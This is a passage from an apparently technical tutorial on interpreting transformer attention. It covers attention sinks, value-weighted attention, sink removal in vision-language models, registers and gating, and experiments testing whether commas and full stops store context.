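|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 17% |
| "Maria" | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 75% |
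| "boat" | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 8% |

The attention map puts BOS first by a wide margin. The products put "Maria" first, with more than four times the contribution of BOS.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study, and found that separators, the first token, commas and full stops all had large weights but small contributions. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads that attended to them most strongly tended to copy the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the first token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, but its attention weight had almost no relation to frequency.

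They also tested a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score, then compared the pairs with a reference alignment. Pairs picked using the products matched the reference more closely than pairs picked using the weights. This is evidence that the products give plausible explanations, but it doesn't show that those explanations are faithful to how the model produced its translations.

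The products can mislead when vectors cancel. Suppose "Maria" adds the vector (0.18, 0), "Peter" adds (−0.16, 0) and "boat" adds (0, 0.04). By length, the two names look at least four times as important as "boat". Together, however, they add only 0.02, half as much as "boat" does. We can see the cancellation by projecting each vector onto the direction of the head's output $o_i$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i\rVert}, \qquad \sum_j p_{ij} = \lVert o_i\rVert .$$

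This gives 0.08 for "Maria", −0.07 for "Peter" and 0.04 for "boat". The scores add up to the length of the output, and the minus sign shows that "Peter" works against "Maria". Two heads in the same layer can cancel in the same way, so it is better to add up the vectors that all heads copy from a position before measuring. Kobayashi and colleagues extend their measure to a whole layer.

Two errors remain even without cancellation. A long vector may have no effect on the answer because a later layer doesn't use it, or it may be a constant that contains no evidence from the text.

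### Dropping sinks and rescaling

A cruder correction deletes the sinks from the attention map. If $S$ is the set of tokens that the measurements flagged as sinks, the remaining weights become

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{s \in S} a_{is}} \qquad \text{for } j \notin S .$$

Dropping the sinks and rescaling the remaining weights needs no access to value vectors once someone has identified the sinks. But rescaling each head separately inflates the contribution of idle heads. Suppose an idle head puts 0.95 on BOS, 0.03 on "Maria" and 0.02 on "boat", and a working head puts 0.10 on BOS, 0.10 on "Maria" and 0.80 on "boat". Rescaling each head and then averaging gives "Maria" 36%, mostly from the idle head. Dropping BOS, averaging the raw weights and rescaling once at the end gives "Maria" 14%. The second order is better because the idle head contributes little to the average.

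The same choice greatly affects rollout. In the earlier example, deleting BOS and rescaling every layer raises the content word's share from 0.2% to 99.98%. Another option is to return the sink's 0.8 to the attending token, because a head that does nothing leaves the residual stream unchanged. Each layer then keeps 0.9 of the weight in place and sends 0.1 to the word, which ends up with $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%. You can't tell from the arithmetic alone which figure is right, so anyone who publishes a corrected rollout should state which rule they used and check the ranking against removal tests.

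### Removing sinks from vision-language models

The most thorough test of removing sinks comes from *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten models that answer questions about images. The questions were about small details in large photographs. Each photograph came with a box around the relevant object, so the researchers could tell whether the attention map pointed to the right place. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token.

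Seven of the ten models had strong sinks. Four of them use full attention, so every layer can attend to the whole prompt. In each of these four, at the layer where the sinks were strongest, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. The sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's.

The key of each image sink pointed in almost the same direction as the key of the model's text sink, which in these four models is the first token. When the researchers gave that key to eight random image tokens, those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. To remove a sink, they therefore edited its key. With $\hat u$ for the direction of the text sink's key, the edit moves the component along $\hat u$ to the median for image tokens:

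$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j\cdot\hat u - \mathrm{median}_{j'}(k_{j'}\cdot\hat u)\big)\,\hat u .$$

The edit keeps the token's value vector and removes only what draws attention to the token. In the four full-attention models, the most-attended image token was never inside the box before the edit, but afterwards it was inside on 16% to 72% of the images, depending on the model. The object gained no attention, and ranked first only because the sinks no longer outranked it. The attention they lost went to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points.

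The key edit changed accuracy by at most three points, and the models gave the same answer as before in 94% to 99% of cases. Forcing the sinks' attention onto the rest of the image raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times in one model, but it didn't improve accuracy and changed the outputs more than the key edit did. So in these models the sinks are mainly a problem for people and programs that read the attention map. One such program crops the most-attended region and shows it to the model again at higher resolution. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and in 10% with the cleaned one.

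Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler repair, blanking every image token above the threshold without changing the model. The last three columns of the table give the share of images whose top token lay inside the box, averaged over the upper half of the layers.

| Model | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Length of their contribution relative to the output | Original map | After blanking | After the key edit |
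|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 0% | 18% | 66% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 0% | 9% | 14% |
| InternVL3-8B (almost no sinks) | 2% | 0.01 | 62% | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 1.20 | 3% | 4% | 3% |

High attention alone is a bad reason to delete a token. Blanking helped less than the edit in the models with sinks, and it did harm in InternVL3-8B, where 85% of the tokens above the threshold were inside the box, so the rule deleted the evidence. A stricter threshold of 10 times an even share reduced that model's 62% to 5%.

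In the Gemma-4 models, a few image tokens look like sinks but contribute heavily to the output. Most layers can attend to only a limited stretch of preceding text, so the text sink is out of reach and these image tokens take its place. Their value vectors are of ordinary length, and their contribution is 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the whole output, which is possible because other tokens partly cancel it. Editing their keys didn't clear the map, and it substantially changed the output of Gemma-4-12B.

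The edit can also fail in small models. Qwen3-VL-2B lost seven points of accuracy because editing an early layer created a new concentration of attention, at nearly 1,000 times an even share. Limiting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers restored accuracy to within the variation between runs.

### Learning which heads to rely on

The corrections so far treat all heads alike, but heads differ in how well their attention reflects what the model uses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the difference from removal experiments. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores source $s$ as

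$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar a^{\ell h}_{s},$$

where $\bar a^{\ell h}_s$ is the total attention that the head pays to the tokens in $s$, averaged over the tokens of the generated statement. Plain averaging is the special case in which all coefficients are equal.

Suppose one head attends mostly to a newline in passage 1, giving that passage a weight of 0.9 and passage 2 a weight of 0.1. A second head attends mostly to the answer in passage 2 and has the opposite weights. Averaging the heads gives both passages a score of 0.5. If AT2 instead uses a coefficient of 0.05 for the first head and 1 for the second, passage 1 scores 0.145 and passage 2 scores 0.905. AT2 can therefore reduce a sink's influence even if no one has identified the sink.

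To train the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran 32 random removals on each. In each removal, they selected each input token with 50% probability and blocked all attention to the selected tokens in every layer. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the original statement changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only needs to be done once per model.

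The tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini for summaries and question answering, and a reasoning model for tracing answers back to its intermediate thoughts. AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient method on both top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. It roughly matched linear surrogate models, which require many new removals for each example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. AT2 scored a new statement in less than half the time of one model run, while surrogates needed at least 32 runs for similar quality.

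They also used the scores to shorten the context in HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two passages hidden among distractors. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the answers more than keeping the passages chosen by a surrogate with 32 removals. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the metric that the training optimized.

AT2's weakness is that it gives each head one fixed coefficient. If a head copies names in some contexts and uses a full stop as an attention sink in others, the same coefficient applies to both, so the sentence containing the full stop still gets credit for the sink attention. AT2 also ignores value vectors and counts only direct attention from the output to each source. If a comma's representation contains information from the words before it, AT2 credits the comma instead of those words. Scoring whole sentences hides this error when the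 comma and those words are in the same sentence.

### Registers in vision models

Image models can have sinks on patches of plain background, which makes their attention maps hard to read. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues proposed training such models with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, that can hold what the model had been storing in the background. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* Registers cleared the attention maps of DINOv2-G, a large image model, and its classification accuracy rose slightly, from 86.9% to 87.3%. The evidence for trained registers is narrow, because DINOv2 was the only model family that Baxevanakis and colleagues could get with registers.

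Their other experiments show that these background tokens hold information about the image. A classifier trained to name what an image shows from a single DINOv2-G token was right 50% of the time with an ordinary token and 68% of the time with an unusually long background token. But the long tokens had lost information about their own patch. A classifier could work out the position of an ordinary token in 45% of cases, but of a long one in only 8%. A heat map that peaks on such a patch is therefore not evidence about the patch itself, even when the model is using what the token holds.

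Training with registers requires retraining the model, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active on the high-norm tokens. The researchers added one blank token to the input, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it, and set the neurons to zero at every other token. The high-norm token then appeared at the new position, outside the image.

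When the cleaned maps were used to separate the main object from its background in OpenCLIP, the overlap with the correct outline rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. In DINOv2 the overlap barely changed, but a method that locates objects from the model's internal features improved from 32% to 54% correct on one dataset. The same method gained almost nothing in OpenCLIP. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which answers questions about images, the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2 while the attention maps became easier to read.

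The researchers moved the activations instead of deleting them, which matters because OpenCLIP's accuracy dropped by about 20% when they only set the neurons to zero. In language models, the BOS token already serves much the same purpose as a register, as does the dedicated sink token from the streaming experiments. Registers would help most with sinks that form on words or punctuation inside the text, but these experiments don't cover that case.

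### Gated attention and other designs

Gated attention can reduce the need for sinks by letting the model scale down a head's output directly. In its simplest form, it computes a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1 from the token at position $i$ and multiplies the head's output at that position by it, $o_i' = g_i\, o_i$. When the head has nothing to contribute, the gate can be near zero, so the head doesn't need to attend to a token with a short value vector.

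*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) shows that gating removes one kind of concentrated attention and increases another. In image models, the paper distinguishes near-null sinks, which have very short value vectors, from broadcast sinks, which have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every position. Setting a near-null sink's value vector to zero changed the final representations very little, while zeroing a broadcast sink's changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with one from another image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it, so most of what these sinks add seems to be constant across images.

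They then trained four versions of a large image model:

| Version | Near-null sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gated | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Separate path for shared information | not compared here | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gated, with the separate path | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

A separate path computes one summary of the whole image and adds it to every position, and a training penalty discourages attention from doing the same. The version with the fewest broadcast sinks was also the least accurate, so a low sink count doesn't indicate a better model. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, both kinds of sink remained but had moved onto the registers.

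Gating also creates a new way to misread attention. Suppose a gated head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Maria" with a gate of 0.01. The attention map shows no sink, but the head adds almost nothing. An analyst must therefore include the gate by using $g_i\, a_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. The sigmoid attention that Gu and colleagues tested avoids this problem, because a low sigmoid weight already means a small contribution if the value vectors are of similar length. All these designs require training, so they can't correct explanations of an already deployed model.

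### Why deleting all formatting tokens goes too far

Most attention to BOS and separators is empty, but deleting every formatting token from the attention map may remove real evidence. In a causal model, BOS is safe to delete, but a comma may not be. Suppose a late head processing the sentence "Maria sold the boat, and later regretted it" reads who did what from the comma. It puts 0.30 of its attention on BOS, 0.60 on the comma and 0.10 on "boat". Dropping BOS and rescaling gives the comma 86% and "boat" 14%, which correctly points to something stored at the comma. Dropping the comma as well leaves 100% on "boat", the wrong word, and nothing in the map shows that anything is missing.

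Weighting by vector length guards against this better than a list of token types does. If the comma's vector in that head is as long as those of ordinary words, the comma keeps its high score. The averages for BERT don't justify deleting commas, because they cover all heads and could hide a few that do read information there. Deciding separately for each token and head is safer, with a token dropped only if its value vector is both short and nearly constant across prompts. A comma that fails either condition should stay in the explanation until patching shows what it holds.

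## How to test whether punctuation and separators carry information

A comma may hold information about the text before it if it gets high attention and its value vector is long and changes with that text. Researchers use five kinds of test to find out whether it does and whether the model relies on that information.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What a positive result proves |
|---|---|---|
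| Decoding | Trains a second model to reconstruct earlier text from the token's activation | The activation contains the information |
| Deletion | Removes the token from the input | The output depends in some way on the token being there |
| Zeroing | Leaves the text alone but sets the token's activation to zero in one layer | The model needs something at that position (necessity) |
| Keeping only | Sets every other token's activation in that layer to zero | The position holds enough to produce the answer (sufficiency) |
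| Swapping | Replaces the activation with one from another input | What the position holds about the text affects the output |

Zeroing is easy to overinterpret. The model may need the position because it stores earlier text there, keeps a constant there (like the massive activations in Llama 2 7B), or uses the position for extra computation. Swapping is more informative because the replacement is a normal activation that differs only in the text it was computed from.

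### Decoding earlier text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text each token's activations contain. They collected a token's activations from every layer, and a small trained network combined them into one vector $e_i$. A copy of the language model then learned to reconstruct the preceding words $w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}$ from that vector alone. The score is the reconstruction loss,

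$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

so a low score means that the vector contains a lot of the earlier text. On fragments of Wikipedia, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average loss in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested. Nouns had some of the highest.

Newer models give similar results for full stops. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained decoders on the full stops that end lists and sentences in seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and GPT-OSS-20b. Each decoder received one full stop's activation from one layer. The decoders recovered simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. They typically recovered more than 85% of short noun lists and more than 50% of complex sentences with every word in the correct order.

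Text can also be decoded from tokens that aren't punctuation. *Rep2Text* (2025) reconstructed the phrase "in the Centre-Val de Loire" exactly from a single token's activation, and got one word wrong in a longer phrase that also had no punctuation at the end. A full stop may decode well largely because the whole sentence is first available there. Which punctuation mark is used also seems to matter little. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that separates true from false statements hardly changed when the prompt ended in a full stop instead of a colon.

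The main weakness of decoding is that a trained probe may find information that the model never uses. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives an example from Llama-70B, which had to track objects that moved in and out of numbered boxes. At the token that identifies the box, a probe could detect with high accuracy that an object had been removed. But cancelling this information there, one layer at a time, didn't make the model answer as if the object were still in the box. The model used information at the object's own token instead.

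### Deleting punctuation from the input

Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed minor words and punctuation from the questions in two benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and BABILong-4k scatters the facts needed for an answer through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The table shows their average results for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

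| Tokens removed | MMLU accuracy | BABILong-4k accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stopwords (common words such as "the" and "and") | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Only those that GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Removing punctuation lowered every model's score, by about one point on MMLU and 3 to 5 points on BABILong. This fits the idea that punctuation helps a model carry information across a long text. But deletion removes cues about sentence structure as well as a possible place to store information, and it produces text unlike most of the model's training data.

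GPT-4o's removals were meant to address the second problem by preserving the text's meaning. They can't address the third, because readable text with half its commas missing is still unusual. On BABILong, this selective removal did slightly more harm than removing every stopword and punctuation mark for two of the four models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. If lost storage were the whole explanation, removing fewer tokens should have done less harm.

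*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives more reason to distrust deletion. In its tests, removing a single token that a person wouldn't need could reduce gpt-5.2's accuracy on a question from 100% to zero, while removing other tokens improved it. The tokens that mattered differed between nearly identical questions, which makes it hard to believe that each of them stored the evidence.

Separators can also affect the output by changing the format of the text. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studied models that miscount a repeated word when only spaces separate the copies. In Llama-3.2-3B, a late feed-forward network pushes the model toward a wrong number it has learned to associate with this format. Every delimiter tested stopped this and restored the correct count, though none helped in two smaller models. Removing the delimiters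 would therefore make Llama-3.2-3B miscount, even if they held no information about the count.

*Think in Sentences* (2026) found that models did better when extra markers separated the sentences in a prompt, and that artificial markers worked better than full stops or newlines. The paper attributes this to a clearer signal of where sentences end.

### How sentiment collects at commas

Interventions inside the network avoid these problems because the text stays the same. In the best-known study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) first looked for a sentiment direction, a direction in the residual stream with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Five methods, some of which used no labels, found similar directions from the adjectives in simple film reviews. In GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between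 any two of these directions was at least 0.73, compared with 0.02 or less for a random direction.

If $u$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, there are two ways to intervene on an activation $h$ without disturbing the rest of it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot u)\,u \quad \text{(ablation)}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \big((h'-h)\cdot u\big)\,u \quad \text{(swapping)}.$$

The first removes the sentiment component, and the second replaces it with the component from another input's activation $h'$. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping the component in one layer reversed the model's sentiment prediction on 53.5% of phrases from real film reviews, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The 53.5% result used a direction chosen for its effect on the output, while directions from simpler methods reversed only 12% to 17%.

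Tigges and colleagues then traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts of the form "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it. Conclusion: This movie is". They found a circuit of nine attention heads. Some heads read the adjective and verb directly from the last position. Others copy sentiment from those words to the final "movie", where later heads read it. They call this indirect pattern summarization. The token that stores the sentiment here is a noun, so a search limited to punctuation would have missed it.

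The researchers tested commas in a harder task with Pythia-2.8b. In each prompt, one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The prompt ends with a phrase such as "John feels very", and the researchers measured the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous". Several heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties", even when the attention was weighted by the length of the value vectors, so these commas weren't just attention sinks.

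One experiment compared the commas with the words before them by swapping value vectors between prompts with opposite sentiment. The attention weights were frozen during each swap so that the model couldn't respond by attending less to the commas. Swapping the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Swapping only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%. The two commas therefore contributed about as much as the words before them. But freezing attention also prevents the model from compensating as it could in normal use.

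The researchers ended each preference phrase with a full stop and added irrelevant sentences after it. With nothing added, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This suggests that storage in the full stops matters more at longer distances, but 22 tokens is very short by current standards.

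The last experiment used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews written by people. The researchers kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Intervention | Fall in accuracy | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 38 points | 71% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18 points | 18% |
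| Replace each comma's whole activation with the average for commas | 19 points | 17% |
| Remove random directions at every token | under 1% | under 1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so only 50 of the 100 points are above chance. Removing the direction everywhere eliminated 38 of those 50 points (76%), and removing it at commas eliminated 18 (36%). Commas therefore account for nearly half of the total effect on accuracy (18 of 38 points), but only about a quarter of the effect on logit difference (18 of 71). People usually cite the accuracy figure, which makes the commas look more important than the logit figure does.

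Replacing the commas' whole activations did about as much damage as removing the sentiment direction alone, so sentiment seems to be most of the information the model uses from commas in this task. An additional control, removing the direction from an equal number of ordinary words, would strengthen the experiment.

### Zeroing punctuation or keeping nothing else

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested whether punctuation is necessary or sufficient for a model to reason correctly. The models answered short logic questions, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with true, false or unknown. In one layer at a time, the researchers zeroed either the full stops and question mark, to test necessity, or everything else, to test sufficiency.

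| Model | Layers where the marks are sufficient | Layers where they are both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | First and last | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The question mark accounts for most of the GPT-2 result. On its own, it was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in layers 7 to 11. But it comes at or near the end of the prompt, where the model must gather whatever it needs to answer, so a word in the same position might have given the same result. The full stops provide better evidence about whether punctuation stores information within the text. They were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, and keeping only the full stops preserved accuracy in layer 7. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7.

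Fine-tuning may have created some of the storage. The models were close to guessing on these questions before fine-tuning and scored 93% to 96% afterward. The contrast between models could also partly reflect differences in how they were fine-tuned, since the researchers updated all of GPT-2's parameters but trained only small additions to the other two.

Second, zeroing takes the network outside its normal range, and the zeroed tokens still take attention. Suppose a head gives one remaining token a score of 2, and 20 zeroed tokens have keys of zero, so they score 0. Softmax gives the remaining token $e^2/(e^2+20)$, or 27% of the attention, and the zeroed tokens get the other 73%. (In GPT-2, constants in the network give zeroed tokens a fixed nonzero key, but they still take attention.) Replacing an activation with its average is less disruptive and can give a different answer. In the counting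 study, with nine words to count, Llama-3.2-3B answered 8 when the late feed-forward network's output was set to zero and 9 when it was set to its average.

The researchers also didn't apply these tests to nouns or verbs. If zeroing all the nouns reduced accuracy as much, the results would be little evidence that punctuation is special. In layer 4, keeping everything except the full stops gave low accuracy, even though keeping the question mark alone was enough. Accuracy fell as the researchers restored more of the other tokens, and they suggest that those tokens dilute the question mark. Whatever the cause, a punctuation mark that is sufficient when every other token is zeroed may not be sufficient in a normal run.

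### Swapping one full stop

The same study also swaps activations between prompts instead of setting them to zero. The researchers ran two prompts, one beginning "Dave is nice." and the other "Ben is purple." They replaced the activation at the first full stop in the first run with the one from the second, then asked "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers as though it had read the second prompt, the full stop must have carried the fact that Ben is purple.

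In DeepSeek, swapping the full stop worked in just over 20% of cases in the early layers. The success rate rose to about 60% in layer 4, then fell back to 20%. Some of the 20% may be lucky guesses, since there are only three possible answers. GPT-2's success rate also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the words of the first sentence worked well in the earliest layers and stopped working at about the layer where swapping the full stop worked best. We would expect this pattern if the model had moved the fact from the words to the full stop.

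In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with shorter context windows rely more on punctuation to compress earlier text, or that Gemma differs because it was trained partly to imitate a larger model. They call these explanations speculative, and comparing three models that differ in size, architecture and training can't show which is right.

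### What models store at separators without training

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to save memory by discarding most of the text a model has read. It keeps the keys and values of the first few tokens, the most recent tokens and all separators, including commas, full stops and newlines. It masks all other tokens, so they get exactly zero attention. This makes it a cleaner sufficiency test than zeroing activations.

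The mask was applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training. The mask always kept the first three tokens. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prompts included eight worked examples.

| Other tokens kept | Share of memory used on GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Nearest 256 and all separators | 47% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
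| Nearest 380 | 48% | 70.9% | 63.4% |
| Nearest 256 and every fourth earlier token | 49% | 72.7% | 62.9% |

For about the same memory, separators were clearly more useful than extra recent tokens or tokens at regular intervals. This is good evidence that an ordinary model already stores useful information at separators, but it doesn't show that separators summarize everything before them. The problem being solved was probably often within the nearest 256 tokens. When it was, the separators only had to preserve what the model needed from the worked examples. On MMLU, the advantage of separators was less than two points.

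Chen and colleagues also trained models with the mask in place. When a separator is the only link to distant text, training forces the model to store information there. After 500 steps of this training, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 56.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for the original model with full attention. This suggests that a model can learn to use separators as memory quite quickly. But an analyst who wants to explain an ordinary model should rely on the results obtained without this training, because ordinary training doesn't cut off access to the words themselves.

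Their explanation for the untrained case is weaker than their measurements. Attention can add information to a comma's activation only when the comma attends to earlier words, not when other tokens attend to the comma. But they argue that separators attract high attention because they are so common, and that tokens with high attention take in more information from others.

### How far the findings extend

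Recent studies of larger models support the idea that tokens in general store context more than they support a special role for punctuation. McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20b's activations for the variable part of a prompt with approximations from a simple equation. The model did best when each token's approximation included the earlier tokens as well as the token itself, with accuracy within 2.4 points of normal on six tasks. When they edited these activations, for example to move "clever" from one noun to another, the output changed as intended about 90% of the time. They had to edit many tokens at once, which suggests the model stores context at many positions.

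*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped activations in Qwen3-8B and in Llama and Mistral models as they solved logic problems. In Qwen3-8B, the important position was the stated truth value in early layers, the last token of the logical expression in middle layers, and the last token of the query in late layers. Other positions had almost no effect. The model families differed in how much each of these positions mattered. Information thus collects at the ends of units, where there is often, but not always, a punctuation mark.

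In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Gemma models to skip computation on less important tokens. In the early layers, the trained models used more computation on punctuation and the BOS token. This is consistent with early layers storing information at punctuation, but the BOS token can't hold anything about the prompt, so extra computation at a token isn't evidence that it stores information about the text.

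The finding that a full stop's activation contains the preceding sentence therefore generalizes well, at least to open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Evidence that models *depend* on punctuation generalizes much less well. The swaps at commas and full stops were done in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and their effects ranged from almost nothing in Gemma to as large as those of the original words in Pythia-2.8b. With current proprietary models, outside researchers can only edit the text, which is the least informative intervention.

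Anyone testing whether a particular model stores evidence at a comma should run the swap on that model, with the chat template it receives in use. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens and differ in one earlier word. The tester swaps the comma's activation one layer at a time, then does the same at an ordinary word after the change to see whether the effect is specific to the comma. Swapping a token before the changed word checks the code. The causal mask makes that token's activation the same in both runs, so any effect there means the code has a bug.

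## How to trace routed information back to its source words

If swapping a comma's activation changes the answer, the comma holds information that the model uses. But the swap doesn't reveal which earlier words supplied that information. To find those words, an analyst has to trace the information back through the comma, and many attribution methods stop before reaching them.

### A worked model with one comma

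Consider a model that reads only the word "dull" and a comma. The word's embedding is the number $x = 1$. An early layer copies it into the comma's state, so $c = x$, and the comma's own embedding has no effect. The last layer computes

$$y = 0.2\,x + 0.8\,c = 1 .$$

| Method | Score for "dull" | Score for the comma | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the contributions in the last layer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
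| Gradient times input | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Remove each token in turn | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Every row is calculated correctly, but the scores differ because the methods measure different things. The last layer takes 0.8 of its output from the comma's position. Gradient times input measures how the output depends on the embeddings. A small increase in $x$ raises $y$ both directly and through the comma, so the word's gradient is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, while changing the comma's embedding has no effect. Removing "dull" eliminates both contributions, while removing the comma eliminates only the 0.8 that passes through it. The removal scores add up to more than the output because that 0.8 needs both tokens and is counted in full for each.

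Highlighting the comma can therefore correctly show where the last layer got its information but misidentify the word that determined the output. Suppose the review had said "lively", with a value of −1. The output would be −1, and the last layer would still take most of it from the comma. Since the comma is the same in both texts, it can't explain why one output is negative and the other positive.

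The removal row also assumes that the attention weights, 0.2 and 0.8, stay fixed. In a real attention head, a softmax sets these weights. If deleting the comma moves its 0.8 to the word, the output stays at 1 and the comma's leave-one-out score is 0, so deleting a token can miss routing completely.

Multiplying the comma's credit by the share of its state that came from each word traces that credit back to the words. If the state were $c = 0.75x + 0.25e$, where $e = 1$ is the comma's own embedding, "dull" would get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 and the comma would keep 0.2. The tracing methods below repeat some version of this step through every layer. They differ in how they compute the shares and which parts of the network they hold constant.

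### When it is safe to exclude formatting tokens

A common shortcut is to leave formatting tokens out of the scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) does this when comparing the token scores for a model's answer with those for the model's explanation of it. To reduce noise, it excludes a published list of "skip tokens", which includes punctuation and formatting markers. Its dataset links over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions with 428,000 explanations.

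Excluding template tokens makes sense in a comparison like this. If the answer and the explanation rank four words in opposite orders, their rank correlation is −1. Adding four template tokens that always get the lowest scores, in the same order, raises the correlation to 0.76, even though the model relied on the words in opposite ways.

Admoni and colleagues also use methods for which the exclusion does less harm. One fits a linear surrogate to 500 random removals, and the other is integrated gradients. In the worked model, integrated gradients gives "dull" the full 1.0, so dropping the comma's score loses nothing. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations of present and absent tokens gives "dull" 0.6 and the comma 0.4, so dropping the comma loses 40%. With scores read from the last layer, it would discard 80% of the output. (Even these two methods measure different things: when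 Admoni and colleagues trained models to be more consistent according to one of them, the improvement didn't carry over to the other.)

Excluding formatting tokens is unsafe under any method if the formatting is itself evidence. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for product names in double angle brackets. The bracket token in the prompt was one of the strongest influences toward the correct continuation, and a skip list that covers punctuation would delete it. Such a list would also delete a minus sign in arithmetic or a parenthesis in code, where these symbols are evidence too.

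Excluding formatting tokens is reasonable if the method scores inputs and the task doesn't depend on punctuation. The tokens should stay in the model's input, with only their scores left out. In a causal model, BOS and the fixed opening of a chat template are safe to exclude under any method. A chat marker *after* the question should be traced before it is excluded from scores based on internal layers. Tan and colleagues use a milder rule. They show special tokens in grey in the heat map and ignore them only when setting the colour scale. It also helps to report how much of the total score the exclusion removed.

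### Relevance propagation and ALTI-Logit

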